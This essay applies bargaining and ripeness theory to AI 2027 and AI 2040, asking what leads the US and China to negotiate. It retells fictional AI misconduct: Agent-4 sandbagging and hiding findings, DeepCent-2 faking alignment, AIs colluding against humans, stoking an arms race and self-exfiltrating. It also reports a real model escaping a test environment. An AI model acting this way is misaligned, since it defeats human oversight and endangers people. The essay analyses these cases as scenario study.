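# What brings rival powers to negotiate in AI scenarios, and what has done so in history

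## What counts as a trigger, and how to test one

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop, published so that readers can judge how plausible each step is. A prominent example, AI 2027, follows a fictional American company and its Chinese competitors as their systems approach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. Governments tend to plan with several scenarios at once. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, describes five futures so that policymakers can test their assumptions against all of them. A scenario forecast instead describes one path, sometimes with a fork, and its writer has to explain why each event follows from the last.

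That obligation is hard to meet in stories about a race between the United States and China, because both governments start out with good reasons to race. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, recommends asking at every point whether the world is in equilibrium, that is, whether each actor has already taken the actions that serve it best. By that standard, two governments that are racing in March cannot sign a treaty in June unless something has changed for them in between. One of the takeaways attached to AI 2027 is that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". A writer who wants the deal therefore needs a trigger, meaning an event or change that leads rival governments to open talks or to accept terms they had refused.

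A well-chosen trigger can also make a scenario more convincing than it should be. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The first estimate should have been at least as high as the second, because it covers a suspension with or without an invasion. The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a scenario in great detail can inflate belief in it, and that readers cannot easily tell which details the rest of the story depends on.

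Historical cases are an imperfect check on a proposed trigger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect, largely in private hands and developing quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because we also learn something from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This reply is stronger when the comparison is used to study what brings governments to negotiate than when it is used to design a treaty, where the difficulty of detecting software matters a great deal.

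### Six triggers and the conditions around them

The five most common triggers in published scenarios are a leak, demonstrated danger, public protest, one side's fear of losing, and a crisis close to war. A leak can be either the theft of a rival's technology or the disclosure of something that a government or company had kept secret. Demonstrated danger is an accident, experiment or discovery that reveals how much harm the technology could do. In AI scenarios it usually involves misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Writers often call the incident a warning shot if it shows the danger clearly without being the full catastrophe. Scenario writers seldom use a sixth possible trigger, the cost of the race itself, which includes the money, chips and electricity that both sides could spend on something else.

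Triggers rarely occur alone. In AI 2027, a theft and a public outcry over a deceptive AI precede the final deal, and by then the Chinese government also knows it is behind. This makes it hard to tell which of these were necessary for the deal.

Background conditions, the lasting circumstances without which a trigger has no effect, explain part of why rivals negotiate. One is parity, a rough equality between rivals in the capability they would limit. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, grants that constant features of international politics cannot explain why states strike a bargain in one instance and fail in another. Likewise, ten years of parity do not explain why talks opened in a particular May. An accident in April might, though the same accident under an earlier leader might have changed nothing. New leaders are a borderline case because they arrive on a known date,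 as a trigger does, but affect how a government reads every later event, as a background condition does. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, cites a study of the Rhodesian settlement by the political scientist Stephen Stedman, who found that a change of leader can bring a party to recognise a deadlock it had not seen in the same objective circumstances.

How far governments go after a trigger also varies. They may only hold talks, or they may agree on a confidence measure, such as a hotline or a duty to notify each other of tests. They may also accept a limit, which is a binding cap on what a state may build or do.

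### A small model of the bargain

Fearon asks why rational states go to war when fighting is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two players must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such divisions the bargaining range.

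The argument carries over to an AI race. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. The leader wins with probability p. Racing costs each side c, and with probability r the race ruins both, which leaves them with nothing. A deal gives the leader a share s of the prize and the rival the remaining 1 − s. The race produces a winner only with probability 1 − r, so each side compares its share with what it could expect from racing:

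- the leader accepts if s ≥ (1 − r)p − c;
- the rival accepts if 1 − s ≥ (1 − r)(1 − p) − c.

With p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and no risk of ruin from the race (r = 0), the leader demands at least 0.75 and the rival at least 0.15. The only possible deals give the leader between 0.75 and 0.85, which rules out an equal split. If both sides come to believe that r = 0.4, the leader would accept as little as 0.43 and the rival as little as 0.07, so an equal split becomes possible. The range of possible deals has width r + 2c, so it grows from 0.10 to 0.50.

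A 40% chance of ruin is high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume 15%, based on expert surveys, in a more elaborate model of a superintelligence race. At r = 0.15, the leader in the simpler model here still demands 0.63. But this calculation treats ruin as no worse than losing, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of victory. If ruin counts as −1 instead of 0, the leader's minimum at 15% falls to 0.48, so the leader would again accept equal terms. Whether leaders accept equal terms can therefore depend as much on how bad they think catastrophe would be as on how likely they think it is.

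Each trigger changes one of three quantities: the leader's chance of winning (p), the risk of ruin (r) or the cost of racing (c). The sizes of the changes below are again invented. Every row starts from p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and r = 0.

| Trigger | What changes | Leader's shares that both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Leak (theft by the rival) | p falls to 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
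| Demonstrated danger | r rises to 0.4 | 0.43 to 0.93 |
| Public protest in the leader's country only | the leader's c rises to 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Fear of losing (felt by the leader) | p falls to 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Near-war crisis | r rises to 0.2 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Cost of the race | c rises to 0.30 for both | 0.50 to 1.00 |

Theft and fear of losing shift the range of deals both sides would accept but don't widen it, because each side demands whatever the other becomes willing to concede. The effect also depends on which side is afraid. If the rival despairs and p rises to 0.95, the rival will accept almost any deal, but the leader will insist on at least 0.90. Danger and cost give both sides a reason to settle. Protest in one country mostly weakens that country's bargaining position.

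The model may overstate how much parity helps. In it, equal terms are acceptable when p is near 0.5, but Roussel and colleagues find that states are also most tempted to race near parity, because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins. Both effects can be real at once, in which case parity would be a condition for an equal treaty and also a reason to race until one is signed.

### Why a deal can exist and still not happen

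In this model, the range is never empty as long as both sides hold the same beliefs about p and r, so a failure to agree must have another cause. Fearon finds two main explanations that are consistent with rational leaders.

One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose the leader puts its own chance at 0.8 while the rival, knowing of a secret project, puts its own chance at 0.4. With r = 0 they demand 0.75 and 0.35, which add up to more than the whole prize. Telling the truth may not help. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected even odds if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not persuade Russia by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A government with a secret AI lead would have much the same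 problem. This is one way a leak can do more than shift p, because a rival discounts what a government claims about itself but has less reason to discount what it stole or what a defector brought out.

The other explanation is commitment. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the race model, suppose the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.9 if it breaks a deal first and drops to 0.7 if the rival does. At r = 0, no deal can hold, because the leader now needs at least 0.85 to stay faithful and the rival will not let it have more than 0.75. At r = 0.4, a range of workable deals reappears, from 0.49 to 0.87, because whoever wins the race after a betrayal may still be ruined.

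Shifting power makes promises harder still. Fearon shows that a declining state may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works through an example in which two countries pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated. By month 24 it would need fewer than six, so the leader would have less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative calibration, voluntary cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling that cost rules it out from the start. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends partly on verification, the means by which each side checks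 that the other is keeping the agreement.

Mistrust alone can keep rival states from pausing. Roussel and colleagues describe two states that both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but race anyway because each fears pausing alone. Gan likewise finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome even where cooperation would be beneficial. A frightening event may considerably widen the range of deals both sides would accept without reducing their fear of pausing alone.

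### The hurting stalemate

Bargaining theory identifies which deals are possible but is less helpful on when leaders will seek one. The theory of "ripeness", developed by the negotiation scholar I. William Zartman, centres on timing. Zartman argues that parties begin to negotiate seriously only when they perceive a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that is painful to both and from which neither can escalate to victory, and also sense that a negotiated way out exists. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe sharpens the perception of stalemate, but the theory does not require one. In this theory, ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiation.

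El Salvador is one of his cases. In November 1989, FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the civil war and entered the capital, but failed to dislodge the government. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, later wrote that the attack had shown the guerrillas that they could not spark a popular uprising, and the country's elites that the army could not protect them.

Several critics, among them Roy Licklider, Barbara Walter and Marieke Kleiboer, have called the theory circular because it judges whether a moment was ripe by whether talks began. Zartman answers that researchers can establish ripeness independently of the outcome, using leaders' own statements of pain and impasse alongside evidence such as casualties and costs. This partly answers the objection, but he also excludes talks held only to gain a breathing space or placate outsiders, and an analyst who wants to save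 the theory can classify any inconvenient negotiation that way. He also admits that the theory doesn't predict when a party will stop trying to break out of a deadlock and start looking for terms, and that pain sometimes hardens resistance, as American pressure did in Iran during the hostage crisis. Pruitt, in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, loosens the claim by treating each side's readiness as a matter of degree, which seems closer to how governments behave.

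In the race model, a hurting stalemate means that c is high and neither side expects to improve its p. A government that believes superintelligence is a year away, and that it may get there first, is not in a stalemate, even though the race is hurting it badly.

### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A trigger has to come before the change of position it is supposed to explain. That change dates from the day a government first accepted something it had refused, which is often long before any agreement is signed. If serious talks were already under way, the event may have sped them up, but that is a weaker claim than saying it triggered them.

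An event that came shortly before negotiations did not necessarily trigger them, because many other events happened around the same time. Decision-makers' records (minutes, cables, diaries) can show whether they were thinking about the supposed trigger, and it helps to decide before reading them what they should contain if it mattered. Fearon, for example, reasoned that if private information about military strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes have written that an opponent's firmness made them less confident of winning a war. He knew of no clear instance. Private papers from the time deserve more weight than speeches, which leaders use to bargain, or memoirs, whose writers already know the outcome.

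Anyone who studies only successful treaties will find a trigger for nearly all of them, so a test should also include comparable events that led to no agreement. The atomic bomb was a vivid demonstration of danger, and Hatz notes that it opened a short period in which statesmen seriously discussed international control of the technology. Yet the Baruch Plan, the American proposal from that period, failed. Where similar shocks produced agreement in one decade but not in another, background conditions probably explain the difference.

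Scenario writers most often have reason to worry about the test of depth of result, meaning how much the rivals committed to. Talks commit a government to very little, and a hotline leaves both sides free to go on racing, but a limit requires each side to give up some chance of winning and to trust the means of checking the other. The deals in AI scenarios tend to be extreme limits. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years. A historical shock that produced only a hotline is evidence that a similar shock could lead to the first meeting in such a story, but much weaker evidence that it could lead to the treaty.

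## AI 2027, where a leak slows one side and machines make the treaty

Governments in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) face almost every common trigger for negotiation: a theft, a whistleblower's leak, evidence of a dangerous AI, public anger, one side's fear of losing and threats of war. None of these leads human diplomats to an agreement of their own. *AI 2027* tells a single story up to October 2027, then splits into one ending where the leading American project races on and another where it slows down. In both endings, superhuman AI systems work out the terms of a treaty between the United States and China.

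The American project belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional company several months ahead of its domestic competitors. The Chinese government gathers the country's best AI researchers and most of its AI chips around a rival company, DeepCent.

### The theft and the Chinese overtures

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) In the story, the theft makes both governments more hostile. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. Nobody proposes talks, even though the theft brings the two sides closer to parity, which could in principle make equal terms easier to accept.

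By August, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House has begun to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like, and whether the United States and China could halt research together if someone discovered a rogue AI. But officials view treaties "less favorably than attempts at unilaterally increasing America's lead". They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres.

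China is losing the AI race, with 10% of the world's computing power for AI while American companies have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AIs speed up its research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speed up theirs 25-fold, and new American restrictions on chip exports will probably widen the gap. The AI Futures Project writes that fear of losing gives China "a natural interest in an arms control treaty", but that its overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere". China's fear gives the United States no reason to ask for less, as in the bargaining model.

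### What the leaked memo changes

In September, OpenBrain's checks suggest that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the system had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Monitoring of its internal activity also shows that it often processes ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team reports these findings in a memo and asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until it knows more. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead.

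In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realise that the Americans had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. This is the broadest diplomatic opening in the scenario, but the summits play no further part in the plot. Unlike the Soviet germ-weapons scientists who defected to rival governments, OpenBrain's whistleblower mainly helps critics at home.

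The White House responds by tightening its control over the company through an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. It is worried about misalignment, the growing power of a private firm, and ordinary problems such as job losses. China shares only the danger of misalignment, so most of the pressure behind the committee has nothing to do with foreign policy. The safety researchers urge the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated "an eleventh-hour treaty". Both options seem extreme to those present.

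The committee then votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The leak and the evidence are the same in both, so two changed votes would be enough to switch the ending. The summary of AI 2027 says that the people making this choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. In the slowdown ending, "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment outweigh that interest.

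OpenBrain gets its best evidence of danger only after it has slowed down. It cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers work out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how to read an AI's internal workings because it planned to use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. If this sequence is realistic, proof of misalignment may not be what brings about a pause, because the researchers here need a pause to find the proof.

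Even so, only the United States has slowed down, and it still intends to win. OpenBrain's replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the company's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

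### Failed diplomacy from December 2027 to June 2028

By December the conditions for a deal look better than they ever have. The slowdown has erased OpenBrain's lead, so the two countries now have similarly capable AIs and neither can gain an advantage in cyberwarfare. The American public has turned against AI. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, and both countries have already worked on ways to enforce an agreement.

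The United States and China agree on nothing. *AI 2027* says that "the main problem is not technical but political". Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that the available checks can guarantee the other's honesty. Their AI systems are equal, but the United States has better prospects because OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so brilliant Chinese researchers can no longer make up the difference. Washington therefore has no reason to think itself in a stalemate. Its next step is to tighten export controls.

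Evidence of danger doesn't lead to any new proposals when it reaches China either. In January 2028, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has similar faults, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick fix that barely reduces performance, and the Chinese leadership picks one that sounds convincing.

In February, OpenBrain's next model, Safer-3, frightens its makers. Asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for a "mirror life" organism, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, that would probably destroy the biosphere. It also gives the President three strategies: do nothing, race hard, or make a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", betting that China may not go to war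 and that, if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war turns nuclear. The Cuban missile crisis makes this gamble easier to judge.

Public anger has little effect on this choice. By March most American voters want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%. The Vice President is running for president on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate promises to be tough on the company's leaders and to deliver some mixture of safety and victory over China. Politicians can give voters who dislike AI an income guarantee or a humbled OpenBrain without negotiating abroad.

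At a summit in June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that Safer-4, by now a superintelligence, strongly suspects China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The suspicion is correct, and the Americans offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then propose tests that China could run in its own datacentres, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, the conversation stalls.

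The summit illustrates Fearon's problem of private information. A rival that wanted to cripple China's best system would also tell Beijing that the system was treacherous, so Beijing has little reason to believe the warning, even though it is correct. AI makes the problem worse because the only tools good enough to check the claim are other AIs. China will not trust American ones, and DeepCent-2 may have corrupted the Chinese ones.

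### The bargain in July

Two AIs break the deadlock in July 2028, when DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray its country. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American overseers, accepts. They divide the resources of space according to their relative power, so Safer-4 gets most of them, and draft what the scenario calls a decoy treaty for the public. It requires both countries to replace their AI chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about this public version, while Safer-4 gives the White House a full account.

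Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why the two governments accept: the AIs make "a compelling case for reliable treaty verification", AI's "blindingly fast" progress causes unease, and the public in both countries wants an agreement.

Officials were already uneasy about the pace of progress in August 2027, and by March 2028, four months before the treaty, American voters wanted AI stopped. These two reasons look more like background conditions than triggers. The new element in July is a means of enforcement that both governments believe in. Once the enforcing AI runs most of the hardware on both sides, it serves as the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack, and neither government has to trust the other. By then both governments also take much of their strategic advice from AIs, and the AIs on both sides recommend the treaty. AI 2027 does not list this advice as a separate reason,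 but it may matter as much as the other three.

The leak and the backlash therefore slow the American project for a few months, but there is no treaty until AIs negotiate one. This makes the scenario a poor guide for anyone who wants an agreement before superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that designing an AI bound to a treaty is impossible today and will become easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. That solution would come only after someone had survived the most dangerous part of the race.

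For China, the treaty also seems closer to surrender than to a deal, although the Chinese leaders do not know this when they sign it. Around 2030, protests break out in China, the country's own AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress them, and a coup that the AIs had planned for years removes the Party from power. A world government under evident American control follows.

### The race ending reaches a similar treaty

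In the race ending, the committee settles for quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and OpenBrain builds Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's interests. In November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that a more advanced American AI could bring down the government in Beijing, and Chinese safety researchers have made him "genuinely scared" of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, the most generous offer human leaders make anywhere in the scenario. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

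The bargaining model shows why one frightened government is not enough. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 and each side loses 0.05 of the prize's value by racing (invented numbers again). American leaders who see no danger would demand at least 0.85 of the prize, while a Chinese government that puts the chance of mutual ruin at 40% would accept as little as 0.01. A deal is possible in theory, but it would have to give the United States nearly all of the prize. Because a pause stops both sides, its terms are closer to equal, so China would have to make up the difference with other concessions and persuade Washington that it would honour them later.

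The treaty comes in 2029, after an arms race that the AIs have encouraged. Early in 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Once both countries have large stocks of drones and missiles, their leaders agree, after "much AI-assisted debate", to end the build-up and replace both AI systems with a single, jointly designed one. The leaders believe this is a diplomatic victory, but the treaty is a compromise between the misaligned AIs, which did not want to fight each other. The system the AIs design together kills almost everyone in 2030.

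This treaty follows a crisis close to war, as treaties often do in stories about arms control. But the AIs that negotiate it helped create the crisis, so we can learn little from it about what frightened human governments would do on their own. The AIs strike their secret bargain weeks before the treaty in the slowdown ending and a year or more before it in the race ending.

### How the authors wrote the endings, and what critics doubt

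The race ending has a stronger claim to being a forecast than the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped it and started over many times. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. The group says it was not aiming for any particular conclusion and found the race ending most plausible. It then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending to show what it considered the most likely way for humans to stay in control.

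The authors' best guess was that a government facing that memo and that backlash would keep going, so the vote to slow down is not a prediction of what a leak would do. The later steps of the slowdown ending, including the treaty, are guesses about what would have to happen for the story to turn out well. The dates are also less certain than the title suggests. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

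Some readers find the slowdown ending too lucky to believe. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, says its author does not take this path "very seriously". On the leak, it notes that if 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem, the vast majority still do not, and that many serious people would dismiss the newspaper's story as exaggerated. The author expects many alarms, each ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore. The author also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry much about misalignment, because leaders used to managing people will tend to see a need for better oversight where researchers see a need for a different kind of mind. The author does not hold this last view firmly, and allows that people with an engineering background might influence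 the leaders.

MIRI also objects that OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 too easily. It argues that such a capable system would have foreseen the danger, perhaps by reading AI 2027, and copied itself out of the datacentre. Some governments might then host it in return for its help. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departs from the slowdown ending at the shutdown. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, which would make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain.

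If either the United States or China stops and returns to older models, MIRI expects it to fall behind at once. MIRI also thinks that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries and restart the work there, and both governments would probably cheat in secret. AI 2027 partly addresses the first objection, since OpenBrain loses its lead and recovers only because the President gives it the computing power of its American rivals, but it addresses the others less. MIRI also finds the scenario's calm 2028 election implausible, and expects a fight over a third presidential term to break up any cooperation with China.

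MIRI finds it much easier to believe that AIs could make a treaty. It thinks an agreement like the one in the race ending could plausibly come in 2028 instead of 2029, and that superintelligences could design a common successor that divided resources fairly between them. Its skepticism is mostly about whether humans would slow down, and whether they could then cooperate without cheating.

An appendix to *AI 2027* had already answered part of this criticism. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with "luck, rude awakenings, pivots", hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. They stress that it is not a plan they would aim for and concede that it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can align AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who mistook the ending for advice, but it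 does not make the ending more likely, and on that question they and MIRI largely agree. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, summed up the outcomes it portrays as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI Futures Project published its actual recommendation that year in *AI 2040*, where human leaders make the deal before superintelligence exists.

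## AI 2040 and other scenarios that reach a deal

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts from a world where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. A deal in 2029 postpones it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's position at the launch was that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

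Thomas Larsen led the project and wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and four others. They assumed that the United States chooses well, but had every other country behave believably and try to thwart the Americans when it has reason to. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes this America in Astral Codex Ten as "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". The scenario therefore assumes that the United States seeks a deal and forecasts that China accepts it.

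### From the first shocks to the 2029 proposal

Pressure on Washington builds over about two years through a series of shocks. Alexander calls them "Mythos moments", after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed the US government in 2026. After several, officials believe events are spiralling out of control and want to slow down. But analysts keep telling them that if America slows down or regulates alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. Fear of this stops officials from acting alone, so they need Chinese agreement.

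*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, sets out the scenario's chapters year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that barely changes the race. By 2028 the datacentres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates' options range from racing at full speed to halting AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario leaves open who wins. The winner carries out the policy they campaigned on.

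In 2029 the new administration calls for an end to the "mad race toward superintelligence" and invites other countries to work with it. Beijing accepts. The first year's terms are crude because they have to be easy to check. Owners of large datacentres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Both countries stop training new models but keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined. Training resumes in 2030 under common rules, with nearly all AI research open to view.

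Within a year, the two governments stop racing and agree to a binding limit, without first setting up a hotline or a notification rule.

### Why China accepts

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project spent more time justifying China's agreement than almost any other part of the scenario. Beijing has been debating the same problems as Washington, including social instability, job losses and the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. It also worries about what the United States might do to it after building superintelligence first. China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off.

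In AI 2027, China offered deals because it feared losing, but the United States rejected them. In AI 2040, the American government has become frightened too. In the bargaining model, American leaders with a 0.9 chance of winning demanded at least 0.85 of the prize because they saw no risk of ruin. If they too come to believe that the risk is 40%, their minimum falls to 0.49, and they can accept equal terms.

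This argument holds only if China is clearly behind in 2029. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the American lead at about six months. If Chinese companies closed that gap, Beijing would gain less from a tie, but Washington would have more reason to offer one.

Kokotajlo's preferred historical comparison for an AI deal is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he points out that the two countries had been close to enemies until then. They then coordinated constantly, even as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He expects an AI deal to look more like this, with hundreds of officials on each side in regular contact, than like a treaty that diplomats sign before going home. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely without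 trust. It explains less about what starts cooperation, because Germany was already at war with both countries and neither government had to be persuaded that the enemy existed.

He finds the nuclear non-proliferation treaty a less exact match. There too, a leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. But AI could turn on the country that builds it or help a president become a dictator at home, and nuclear weapons posed little risk of the first and none of the second. The leader in AI therefore has reasons to hold back that have nothing to do with its rival.

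### The odds the project gives its own plan

Larsen and his colleagues do not expect governments to follow their plan. Hamamoto reports that five of the six gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. All five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely outcome, at 25% to 50%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining these estimates gives only about a 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and remains largely intact for a decade.

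In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a testing environment and hacked an outside organisation, which its developers had not intended. This warning shot led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate for the full-speed race from 30% to 20%, but he raised his estimate for Plan A, which involves a deal with China, only from 15% to 18%. Most of the probability he removed from the race went to responses other than Plan A.

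Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will fall apart. He cites as precedents the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which "barely made it two years".

If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it, because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research would go about ten times faster with a hundred times more computing power. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new datacentres. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them and the owner would rather destroy them than lose them. Larsen's team calls this "mutually assured compute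 destruction". It addresses Fearon's commitment problem, since a government that broke the agreement would lose much of what it needed to win the race afterwards. But Friedman warns that such exposed sites could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis or during a false alarm.

### What the critics say the scenario takes for granted

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation" on which the policy depends. In AI 2040, an alarmed president quickly takes control of private laboratories, reorganises their computing power, and binds the country to an international regime for a decade. Friedman argues that an election mandate does not give a president the administrative apparatus to do this. In the real United States, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

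Larsen and his colleagues openly assumed American wisdom as a rule of the exercise, so part of this criticism does not apply to them. Friedman's objection about China still does, because they meant China's behaviour to be realistic. He accuses the project of expecting Beijing to agree once it understands the stakes, as though it disagreed only because it lacked information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreign inspectors can examine. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as a matter of regime security, and it can use AI to strengthen its hold on the country.

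Friedman also doubts that any division of the benefits would satisfy both governments. He thinks Washington would reject Plan A because it gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that kept America decisively ahead as containment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected dozens of responses, relays a similar view from a commentator called Yishan, that China might accept equality with the United States but would never agree to give up the chance of reaching it. Mowshowitz concedes that if this is right, there may be no deal that both would accept.

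This objection is strong if both governments care mostly about relative power, but weaker if they fear ruin, because fear makes each willing to accept less. Friedman replies in effect that a common danger does not decide who gets what. That is true, but when both sides would accept a wider range of deals, a clumsy compromise is more likely to fall within it. However, AI 2040 assumes that the American government is frightened.

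A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that politicians may not connect AI with China at all, and that if voters are angry at AI companies, a candidate's simplest promise is to take the companies over. The Defense Production Act gives a president some of the powers needed, though the president in AI 2027 uses it to strengthen the American side of the race.

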